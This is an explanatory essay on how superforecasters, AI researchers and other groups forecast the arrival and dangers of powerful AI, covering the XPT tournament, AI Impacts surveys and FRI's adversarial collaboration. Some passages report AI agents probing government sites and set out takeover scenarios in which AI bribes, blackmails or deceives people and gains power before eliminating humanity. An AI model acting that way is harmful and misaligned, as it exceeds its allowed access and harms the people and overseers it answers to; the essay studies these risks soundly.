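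Some participants doubted that the experts knew much about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most of the others, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he had met there, and that FRI had apparently picked people for having a respectable publication on one of the tournament's risks. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes him and adds that some of the "AI experts" may have been people who build robot arms. McCluskey admitted that he had seen only a small part of the tournament, and the remark about robot arms is a guess, so this is weak evidence about the experts as a whole.

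There is better evidence that the experts were unusual in another way. The reader who raised the anchoring objection also noted that, by FRI's figures, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them think advanced AI is among the world's most urgent problems. People at those meetups will have heard the case for early and dangerous AI many times. The XPT therefore compared superforecasters with a group much more familiar with that case than a random selection of AI scientists would be, though this doesn't make the case wrong.

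Some of the XPT superforecasters may not have been superforecasters. One participant wrote in an online discussion that FRI had apparently counted him as one though he wasn't, and a second suspected that the selection hadn't been strict. If they were right, the group was a little less skilled than its name implies, but a few misclassified people among about thirty would hardly change the median.

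### Other groups that forecast at the time

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a much larger sample of AI researchers, drawn from people who publish at leading machine learning conferences. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 respondents, whose combined forecast for machines that can do every task was 36.6 years, or about 2059. Three surveys of AI researchers from 2017 to 2019 that Hadshar lists gave medians between 2060 and 2068 for roughly the same thing. The superforecasters' 2060 is close to these forecasts, while the nine XPT experts' 2046 looks unusually early.

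The dates 2059 and 2060 are close partly by coincidence, because the two questions were different. Doing every task better than people is a harder test than the XPT's four criteria, so the researchers would presumably have given an earlier date for the criteria. They also assumed that science would continue without major disruption, whereas XPT participants had to allow for wars and catastrophes, and some gave later dates for that reason. Both differences suggest that the researchers expected advanced AI sooner than the superforecasters did, by an unknown number of years.

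Hadshar goes further and argues that the superforecasters' views imply a date after 2080 for machines that can do every task, at least two decades later than the researchers' date. But that figure comes from Cotra's model, which the superforecasters probably didn't accept. The superforecasters also gave a 13% chance to AI that could fully replace human labour by 2070, which is practically the same forecast as the 20% chance researchers gave in 2023 to the automation of all occupations by 2079. The superforecasters were therefore either decades more cautious than the researchers or in line with them, depending on whether one uses the researchers' answer about tasks or about occupations.

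Some forecasters also expected AGI much sooner than the XPT's experts did, as the Metaculus medians of 2028 and 2040 show. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent competition record, published its estimates in January 2023. It defined AGI as a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a person from the top 5% who could consult experts. The table compares its answers with those to the XPT's Bostrom question.

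| Chance of AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% | 19% |
| XPT AI domain experts, October 2022 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 13% |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 25.2% |

Samotsvety's forecast implies a 50% date of about 2040, earlier than either XPT group's. Its members are strong forecasters, so a good forecasting record alone can't explain why the XPT superforecasters expected AI to arrive late. 80,000 Hours notes that Samotsvety had engaged far more deeply with AI than the XPT superforecasters had, but also that its members were more likely to have joined because they already thought AI was important. It raises a similar concern about Metaculus, whose AI questions seem to attract people unusually keen on the subject. Samotsvety also made its forecast after ChatGPT's release, and had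 shortened its estimates considerably since 2022, so some of the difference comes from three months of surprising news.

Interest in AI seems to predict when people expect transformative AI better than being an expert or a superforecaster does. Forecasters who followed AI closely gave early dates, while a broad sample of researchers who publish on it gave late ones. We cannot tell from surveys like these whether interest leads people to expect AI early or the expectation makes them interested.

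The last column of the table matters more for late arrival than the medians do. Samotsvety expected AGI much sooner than the XPT experts, but it put more probability on "after 2100 or never" than they did. Its yearly chance of AGI falls from about 4.5% before 2030 to 1.3% after 2050, and the later figure is below the 2.3% implied by the superforecasters' answers. Its members may have thought that if AGI hadn't arrived by 2050, something must be seriously wrong with current methods. Choosing different forecasters therefore changes the early part of the forecast much more than the late part.

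### What AI researchers have said since

AI Impacts has repeated its survey with almost identical questions, so the answers can be compared over time. The median date for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that respondents to the latest round answered in December 2024 but the results did not come out until September 2026. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

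By the end of 2024, the wider field expected machines that could do every task to arrive a few years before the date the nine XPT experts had given in 2022 for a lesser achievement. This shift doesn't prove the nine right, but it suggests that they had changed their minds before their colleagues, perhaps because they had been thinking about advanced AI for longer.

The forecast dates depend on the question's wording in every round of the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in 2023 the surveyed researchers' median for the automation of all occupations was more than 69 years later than their median for machines that can do every task. In the latest round, the median for all occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. That is four times the fourteen-year gap between the XPT groups, and Portfolio reports that the researchers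 who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a reasonable case that the 2023 survey represented the field. The group wrote to every author it could contact from six leading publication venues, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid people to take part. About 15% did, and hardly anyone dropped out after starting. The group also found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and tended to expect powerful machines earlier, so a balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

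The latest round is weaker on this point. Only 10% of 19,874 invited researchers replied, leaving 1,580 after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts also thinks that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from. If those employees share their leaders' expectations, including them would bring the date forward again.

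### What survives of the gap

The fourteen-year gap comes largely from which people were in the tournament. If the 738 researchers of 2022 replace the nine domain experts, the gap shrinks to about one year, although the researchers were forecasting a harder achievement. If Samotsvety replaces the superforecasters, the forecasters expect AGI about six years before the AI experts expect advanced AI. No sample is clearly the right one, but the nine experts are the hardest to defend as representative of what AI researchers believed in 2022.

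Among the people who took part, the domain experts thought powerful AI more likely than the superforecasters did when FRI gave both groups the same question, typically giving it about twice the odds. The gap in years depends on the question's wording, so any single figure should be quoted with its question. The gap was fourteen years on the four criteria and about seventeen on the Bostrom question. On the strict definition of AGI, if the superforecasters' yearly chance had stayed constant, they would have reached the experts' 20% only around 2099, nearly thirty years later than the experts.

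The disagreement about danger persists better when different people are surveyed. In every round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The XPT's domain experts had given 3% for extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters 0.38%. The researchers' figure also covers loss of power, so it should be somewhat higher, but it is about thirteen times the superforecasters'. The presence of effective altruists and other people already worried about AI can't explain the gap either, because in 2023 AI Impacts found the same 5% median among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought.

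That last group's answers also call for caution, because people who have barely considered a question may say 5% when they mean "unlikely", and in FRI's survey the public's estimates of this kind fell a long way when the format changed. Superforecasters, unlike most researchers, have years of practice in telling 5% from 0.5%. Most of the gap on danger remains when different people are chosen, but some of it may come from how comfortable each group is with very small probabilities.

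## What reasons did forecasters give for longer and shorter timelines?

Most of what we know about the forecasters' reasons comes from the XPT teams' written summaries. Hadshar sorted the arguments in them by whether they favored an earlier or a later date. The quotations have team numbers but usually don't show whether a superforecaster or an expert made the argument, so we can't list each group's reasons separately.

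On the Bostrom question, team 337 reported forecasts near 0% by 2030, 15% to 40% by 2050 and about 70% by 2100, and gave the over-optimism of past predictions as a reason. Team 344 reported forecasts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, supported by an argument that only a catastrophe unrelated to AI was likely to delay AGI past 2050.

A few participants said which group gave a particular reason. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, reported that many superforecasters saw recent progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. But FRI, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, denied that superforecasters doubted AI's dangers mainly because they expected an "AI winter", a period when technical progress slows. Both can be true, since someone can expect steady progress and still think people exaggerate its consequences.

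One of the experts, a biology specialist, wrote in a comment on Astral Codex Ten that on AI questions they "just went with what everyone else was predicting". If others did the same, copying partly explains why the AI specialists' medians were so close to those of the experts as a whole.

Team 341 said its members disagreed about dates because they started from different points. Those who gave early dates projected forward from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those who gave late dates started from roughly 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI.

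### Counting the years without AGI

The case for longer timelines can be expressed simply as a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. For AGI, the obvious past cases are the years in which researchers tried to build it and failed.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the probability that something will happen again when it has happened every time so far. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of *N* days. Three sunrises aren't enough to make another certain, so his rule adds two imaginary days, one with a sunrise and one without. The probability of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2).

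The field of AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2022 it had gone 66 years without AGI. By Laplace's rule, the chance that 2023 would also pass without it was 67/68, the chance for the year after that was 68/69, and so on. The chance of getting through all 28 years to the end of 2050 is

67/68 × 68/69 × … × 94/95 = 67/95, or about 71%,

because each denominator cancels the next numerator. That leaves 29% for AGI by 2050. The same calculation over 78 years gives 67/145, or 46%, for no AGI by 2100, which leaves 54% for AGI.

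| Chance of AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, counting from 1956 | 11% | 29% | 54% |
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| XPT AI domain experts, October 2022 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The superforecasters gave AGI a lower probability by 2050 than Laplace's rule does and a higher one by 2100, so they weren't simply applying the rule. Changing the rule's starting year wouldn't make it match their forecasts, because each year without AGI lowers the rule's probability for the next year, from about 1.5% in 2023 to 1% in 2051. The superforecasters' implied yearly probability rose from 0.13% before 2030 to 2.3% after 2050. They seem to have thought that AGI was some distance off but that researchers were getting closer to it, a view they couldn't have reached just by counting years without AGI.

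Laplace's rule also has a serious flaw, because it gives a 50% chance of success on the first try, before any evidence comes in. Applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and a 91% chance within ten. Those probabilities were unreasonably high, and the high starting point still raises the rule's estimates decades later. Davidson (2021) tried to fix this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*.

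Davidson replaced the 50% with a much lower first-trial probability, based on rough comparisons with other cases, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He favored values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. With 1 in 300, his formula gives a chance of *k* ÷ (299 + *N* + *k*) that AGI arrives in the next *k* years after *N* failed ones. Starting from 2022, the chance is 7% by 2050 and 18% by 2100, about a quarter and a third, respectively, of the figures from Laplace's rule.

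This version still treats each calendar year as one try. Davidson also tried counting each given percentage increase in AI researchers' total work, or in the computation used for the largest systems, as a try. When effort grows quickly, many tries fit into a few years. In 2021, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting research work and 15% counting computation. Averaging over these, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35% for 2100.

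Team 341 quoted Davidson's figures from a summary by the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, alongside higher ones from other methods. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point, based only on how much effort had gone into AI and the fact that it had not yet succeeded. They don't account for how close current systems are to succeeding.

A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains the method, objected that a "first trial" of AGI makes no sense, and that its probability can't tell us about all later trials. Davidson concedes that research isn't literally a series of coin tosses, but argues that the choice of inputs affects the answer far more than the coin-toss model does. That is a fair defense of the mathematics, but the result is then only as good as the comparisons behind the 1 in 300 estimate. His most useful finding may be that sixty-odd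 years of failure are weak evidence against AGI soon. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must have thought from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Would bigger models be enough?

Several teams thought that the methods of 2022 would stop producing progress, although AI systems had so far kept improving along the scaling laws as developers used more computation. Team 343 described the "scaling hypothesis", which holds that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs, and noted that its growing popularity had made short timelines more credible. Teams 340, 341 and 342 reported the opposite view, that deep learning has limits that more computation and data can't remove. Team 340 expected AGI to need at least one major change of approach and probably a few. Nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come, so people who think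 AGI needs one spread their probability over many decades.

Team 343 added that earlier AI methods had also expanded what machines could do and then hit a limit. Progress of this kind follows an S-shaped curve, which looks like exponential growth until it bends, so extending the trend line would miss the limit. But for the same reason, we can't know that the limit is close, and team 336 admitted that most of its members might be drastically underestimating near-term progress.

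Growth in the length of tasks that AI models can complete hasn't slowed yet. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, and its tasks can't reliably measure beyond sixteen hours.

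This doesn't fully confirm the scaling hypothesis, because developers also changed their methods. From 2024 they relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training rewards successful attempts. The teams that expected something beyond bigger language models were partly right, but they thought the next idea might take decades, when it took about two years.

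A more specific worry was a shortage of training data. In 2022 the AI company DeepMind trained a language model called Chinchilla and showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Team 336 concluded that models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would not have enough text to train properly, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Team 340 thought text-based systems might be "hitting a wall", but one member doubted that this would last because video and other data could still expand.

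Reinforcement learning has eased this shortage, because a model can produce its own practice attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Team 341's complaint that nobody has digitized most human behavior still applies to much ordinary work. Davidson has since argued, in a 2026 article for the research organization Forethought, that data bottlenecks would slow but not prevent an "intelligence explosion", meaning very rapid progress once AI systems do the research on better AI.

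### Would the money run out?

The teams' claim that growth in spending would soon stop is the easiest to check. The tournament asked how much the computation for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Many forecasters expected little growth, for reasons that Hadshar collected in a comparison with Epoch's model:

- Costs had stopped rising. Team 337 thought they had been stuck at around $10 million for several years.
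- The earlier trend was impossible to sustain. Team 341 cited an estimate that it would reach $200 billion for one experiment by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of even the biggest companies.
- Companies were cutting back. Team 336 wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over" and pointed to Meta and Google.
- Larger models might not pay. One suggestion from team 340 was that the recent spending had been researchers showing off, and that companies were about to come to their senses.
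- Cheaper chips and better algorithms would let developers do more for the same money.

The two groups differed in their spending forecasts, but by less than their timelines suggest. Superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending would grow 6% to 11% a year, and those of experts of all kinds implied 6% to 20%. Epoch used 34% to 91%, extrapolating from past trends with research that came out after the tournament. Both groups accepted some version of the argument that spending would level off, and spending growth accounted for more of the difference between their results and Epoch's default date than any other input did.

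The forecasts of spending on the largest AI experiment were wrong within months. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the largest experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Astral Codex Ten reported in 2023 that, according to a leak, GPT-4 had cost $63 million to train. If the superforecasters' figure doubled every 8.4 years, as they expected, the largest experiment would cost only about $300 million in 2050.

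Spending has since moved much further from their forecasts. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' combined planned capital expenditure at $725 billion for the year, most of which now goes on data centers and chips. This isn't the cost of a single experiment, because the same equipment also serves customers and runs many smaller experiments. But with plans this large, the industry has not come to its senses in the way team 340 imagined. The four companies include Meta and Google, which team 336 had named for cutting back.

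Team 341 was right that spending couldn't keep growing at its old pace, since no company spent $200 billion on one experiment in 2024. But its conclusion was mistaken, because spending could still grow more slowly, and it had a lot of room to grow between $10 million and the budget of a large company. The summaries also included arguments for higher spending, which have held up better. Team 336 mentioned strong competition between wealthy companies, and team 343 expected spending to rise as AI created new value.

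### Driverless cars and the last few percent

Even if the money and data held out, some forecasters thought the hardest work would come at the end. Team 343 gave the example of driverless cars, where the first 90% of the problem took about 10% of the work. At that ratio, a system that reached 90% in five years would need about 45 more to finish if work continued at the same pace.

Some forecasters also worried that skill at individual tasks wouldn't generalize. A single system had to meet all four criteria for advanced AI, which team 341 thought would be much harder than meeting each one separately. Team 343 cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that even the best systems were still highly specialized. In reply, team 336 pointed to Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could handle many different kinds of task.

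Some reasons for a late date had little to do with AI's abilities. Team 336 doubted that anyone would build a system with exactly those four skills, so the question might not resolve until a much better system had them as a by-product. Even then, proving that it could play *Montezuma's Revenge* might not be anyone's priority. Team 338 noted that researchers might pick another game. A forecaster who took these reasons seriously would give a later date for the question than for powerful AI.

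The worry about generalization has held up poorly, at least in its 2022 form. The leading systems are now general ones that write software, answer questions in most academic fields and hold long conversations. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 tests generalization more closely by putting a system into unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), the best leading model scored about 0.5% when the test came out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that a newer model scored 62.7% on its standard set-up, and 99.9% on a set-up with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The 62.7% score is still well short of full marks, but it came only six months after the 0.5%.

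The argument about the last few percent has held up better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Writing code was evidently not the slowest part of producing software. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases is a small sample, and the agents may soon do better, but the pattern is the one team 343 described.

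### Wars, regulation and other interruptions

The teams said that wars, economic downturns, laws, deliberate slowdowns and catastrophes unrelated to AI could delay transformative AI even if research would otherwise move quickly. Team 341 added attacks on AI systems, such as corrupting their training data. A member of team 336 raised the possibility that we live in a computer simulation whose operators would block AGI.

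These possibilities mostly affect the far end of a forecast. The latest answer for advanced AI in team 338 was "never", based on the belief that the chance of human extinction over such a long period was above 5%. Anyone who believes this cannot give a date for the 95th percentile, however fast they expect research to go. Team 339 pointed out that wars could also speed up AI development by starting an arms race instead of halting the work.

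No war or depression has stopped AI development since 2022, and the interruptions of 2026 came from the developers. In September the Associated Press reported, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. An earlier OpenAI pause, in the summer, lasted two weeks and covered only some of its training. Pauses of this length can't move a median by decades, but they show that team 344's argument about intentional slowdowns was reasonable and that strong capabilities can themselves trigger a delay. A long slowdown would need a government or a group of companies to sustain it against competitors, which none has done so far.

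### The record of past predictions

Several teams distrusted early forecasts because so many had failed. Team 336 cited Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for bold technological predictions, and team 337 cited his predictions for 2019. Some members of team 342 argued against putting much weight on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of disaster from AI, because they thought he was overconfident and often wrong. According to McCluskey, skeptics also remembered technologies such as the internet that had raised economic growth less than enthusiasts expected.

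Other forecasters used much the same evidence to argue for shorter timelines. Team 341 suggested that, without strong arguments to the contrary, it might be wise to defer to people who had thought hard about the question, such as Ajeya Cotra, the Metaculus community and Kurzweil. Cotra had recently moved her dates earlier, and Metaculus's median for its weaker version of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022. Team 343 noted that AI research had lately reached milestones faster than experts predicted, and that researchers often define a seemingly impossible task and then achieve it within a decade or two.

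Both accounts of the record can be true because they cover different periods. Early AI researchers were much too optimistic. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared 352 AI scientists' predictions about 32 specific milestones with what had happened six years later, and concluded that they had been about right overall. A review that Piper helped to draft found that machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most others were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023.

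Team 337 also cited a claim that Metaculus was too optimistic about technology. However, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found only weak and inconclusive evidence of bias.

The teams therefore had good reason to discount bold predictions from the 1960s, but little reason to discount those from 2022 as heavily. Forecasters who discounted both equally chose the wrong comparison, though this was much harder to see at the time.

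### The best case for slow timelines now

People who still expect slow progress towards AGI have better arguments in 2026 than the ones that failed. The strongest is a corrected version of the spending argument. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77% a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current annual US output. Spending growth would have to fall towards the growth rate of the economy long before then. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computation.

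By a rough calculation, if spending grows by 77% a year and chip prices halve every two and a half years, as in Cotra's model, the computation a developer can buy doubles about 1.2 times a year. Spending accounts for about 0.8 of those doublings and cheaper chips for 0.4. If spending grew only as fast as an economy growing by 3% a year, computation would double about 0.45 times a year. Under the version of Davidson's method that counts growth in computation, researchers would then get fewer than half as many tries each year as they do now. On this view, the chance of AGI is high for a few years and then drops, so if AGI hasn't arrived by the mid-2030s, it might take a long time. The superforecasters of 2022 instead expected low chances early and higher ones later.

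Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has a different objection: in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that a system needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and that text is a poor source for this. Together with the evidence on the last few percent, this makes a coherent case that AI could keep getting better at well-defined tasks while the parts of human work that are hard to specify or check remain beyond it for decades.

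The main weakness of the case for late arrival is that its earlier proponents repeatedly predicted limits that developers then passed. The limit on spending is real because it depends on the size of the economy, but better algorithms could make up for part of the resulting slowdown in computation growth. The case also weakens if AI systems take over much of the research, since the number of capable researchers would then no longer depend on how many people the field can train. Late arrival still deserves a substantial probability, but the reason has changed from the many years of failure before 2022 to the possibility that today's unusually fast growth in effort ends before AGI arrives.

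### Why neither side persuaded the other

McCluskey's account of the tournament, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, helps explain why such different arguments changed so few minds. FRI asked each participant to concentrate on at least fifteen of the 59 questions in the persuasion stages and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey thought this spread the discussion too thin and would have preferred to focus on the main cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's forecast on a larger question. His examples were when AGI would become dangerous if its goals didn't match ours, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability.

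McCluskey's main success was with a participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, and the participant began to think the problem might be solvable. A better discussion might have included more exchanges like this, since McCluskey suspected that the participant had several similar cruxes he never got around to describing.

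McCluskey also blamed his own preparation. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where many people expect powerful AI soon, that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people thought recent advances were hype. When he met them, he couldn't explain why he thought AI was underrated. His impression was that the share of human thinking the most general AI could replace had risen from under 1% a decade earlier to about 10% in 2022. But he couldn't turn this impression into evidence that would persuade anyone else, and without it a superforecaster had little reason to give up a base rate.

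Another participant agreed with McCluskey's criticism of the format but took the other side of the argument. He wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that most people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with serious criticism of their views. Each side therefore thought the other was poorly informed. Both complaints may be fair, since each man could see only a small part of the tournament and AI was only one of its subjects.

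McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. The other half would then come from different views of what powerful AI would do, which the tournament's format was even less suited to settling. FRI recognized the problem and arranged a second exercise that focused more tightly on AI and put much more effort into finding the sources of the disagreement.

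## Do the two sides disagree about when powerful AI arrives or about what follows?

In April and May 2023, FRI ran its second exercise, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagree work together to find what evidence would change their minds. It recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, but they disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by then, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. After eight weeks, the median skeptic put the chance at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

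In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists. The median skeptic gave such AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

FRI also asked when, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

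FRI chose the participants for their very low or very high estimates of catastrophe, so a large gap on danger was guaranteed. It didn't choose them for their views on when powerful AI would arrive, so the closeness of their 90% and 88% estimates is more informative. The skeptics' median year of 2450 is much less reliable. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never" and one didn't answer, so the median depended on a few people's guesses about the distant future, and a different answer from one of them might have moved it a long way. Still, the skeptics clearly expected a long delay, or no displacement at all, after AI had overtaken people at most mental work.

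### What the skeptics thought 2100 would look like

At a participant's suggestion, FRI surveyed both groups about the state of the world in 2100. Some of the outcomes used the average life evaluation, a score from 0 to 10 that people in each country give their own lives. The median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022. These are the median probabilities, with closely related outcomes added together:

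| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 10% | 12% |
| Powerful AI exists but isn't widely deployed | 20.4% | 4% |
| Widely deployed, median country scores above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Widely deployed, median country scores 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Widely deployed, median country scores below 4 | 6.5% | 3% |
| AI halves the population without causing extinction | 1% | 5% |
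| AI causes extinction | under 0.1% | 15.5% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The concerned group put most of its probability on extreme outcomes, with 38% on a world far happier than today's and 15.5% on extinction. The skeptics gave their highest probability to a world with powerful AI where people are about as satisfied with their lives as they are now. They also gave a higher probability than the concerned group to widespread misery and a much lower one to widespread happiness, so they weren't simply more optimistic.

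### Why powerful AI might change the world slowly

Rosenberg and colleagues read the skeptics' written reasons and held follow-up calls with three of them to learn how the skeptics reconciled powerful AI by 2100 with human control until 2450. One answer was the driverless-car argument, which the XPT teams had also made, that AI might do 95% of mental tasks and still leave a "long tail" of important ones that need people.

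The arithmetic only partly supports this argument. If the remaining tasks take up 5% of all working time and AI can't speed them up, each worker could produce at most twenty times as much as before, even if the other 95% took no time at all. People would still be essential to the economy, but a twenty-fold rise would be an enormous transformation. The long tail is therefore a better reason to expect people to keep control than to expect life to stay the same.

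The skeptics also pointed out that the definition covered only cognitive performance. They cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, such as walking or handling objects, are often harder for machines than tasks people find difficult, such as advanced mathematics. If AI's physical skills lag behind, so will its power over land, factories and weapons. One skeptic, whom FRI calls Ash, doubted the more extreme scenarios partly from knowing how hard it is to keep machines running.

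The concerned group replied that AI wouldn't need robots. A participant called Quentin argued that it could act entirely through computer systems, or bribe or blackmail people into acting for it. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that AI could do no harm without a body, but a weaker one on economic growth, because hired or blackmailed people still build houses at human speed.

Another reason was slow adoption. Blake, a skeptic, said that people often predict a new technology will replace the old one, but the old one persists because people are attached to it. Ash argued that the consumer market for any new technology that will be widely used by 2030 should already have started. The skeptics also thought that powerful AI might go unused because it cost too much or because governments decided against it, which is the 20.4% in the table.

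The concerned group conceded the most on the delay in integrating AI into the economy. When FRI asked participants afterwards for the other side's best arguments, Quentin, a member of the group, named this delay. Zoe, another member, wrote that integrating AI into the economy was much harder than making laboratory demonstrations and had yet to happen to any substantial extent.

Their main reply was that AI would speed up its own development. Once a system matched human researchers, developers could run many copies of it for less than the researchers' salaries, and the copies would build better systems. AI might then go far beyond human level before most companies had adopted the human-level version. This argument holds only if research can speed up while the rest of the economy moves slowly. If better AI needs new chip factories and power stations, the time it takes to build them will slow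 AI progress too.

### Why powerful AI might not be deadly

Some of the skeptics' arguments would apply even if AI changed the world quickly. They thought that few of the vast number of goals an AI could have would require killing everyone. Blake compared us to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but have never tried to hunt down everywhere on Earth. The concerned group answered that an AI could wipe us out without wanting to, by using the resources we live on for something else. They said it might also see us as a threat, since people who had built one powerful AI could build a rival.

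The skeptics also thought it would be very hard to kill everyone. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in northern Canada that can be reached only by air or sea. Another skeptic noted that about three quarters of the people of Papua New Guinea live in rural areas at subsistence level, so more than 7 million people might survive in that country alone. Pascal, in the concerned group, replied that an AI could first spend years gaining public support and reshaping the world until very few people lived out of reach.

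The difficulty of reaching the last survivors explains only part of the gap on danger. FRI also asked for the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant gave 32%. Blake's estimate was 1.5%, several times higher than for an existential catastrophe but far below the concerned group's.

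### Long chains of argument

The two groups also reasoned differently, in ways that Rosenberg and colleagues thought went beyond AI. According to Teshi, one of the concerned participants, skeptics multiply the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and get a small chance of extinction, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive and get a small chance of survival.

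Suppose extinction needs five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance. The probability of extinction is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. Now suppose survival needs five things to go right, each with an 80% chance. The probability of extinction is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Both calculations are correct, and neither uses an extreme probability for any step. The answer depends mostly on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default.

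Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is also correct only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps have happened. A single cause, such as a system that is very good at deceiving people, could make several steps go wrong together, and multiplying their separate probabilities would then make extinction look much too unlikely. The same mistake can make survival look too unlikely, because a competent government might get several safeguards right together.

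The skeptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake suspected that people had put a lot of thought into detailed scenarios that would bear little relation to reality. The concerned group thought past technologies were a poor guide to something unprecedented. They preferred to compare AI to the arrival of humans, which was often followed by the extinction of other large animals. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, which introduces an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, adds that skeptics generally saw the world as more resilient to catastrophe. It also says the two sides differed on how well humanity could coordinate and regulate AI.

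On one recorded call, Wesley, a concerned participant, asked Blake whether he thought AI far more capable than people would turn out fine, or would be terrible but wouldn't arrive this century. Blake said he didn't discount either scenario. Wesley couldn't see how that was compatible with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, especially as Blake also doubted that anyone would invent adequate safeguards in time.

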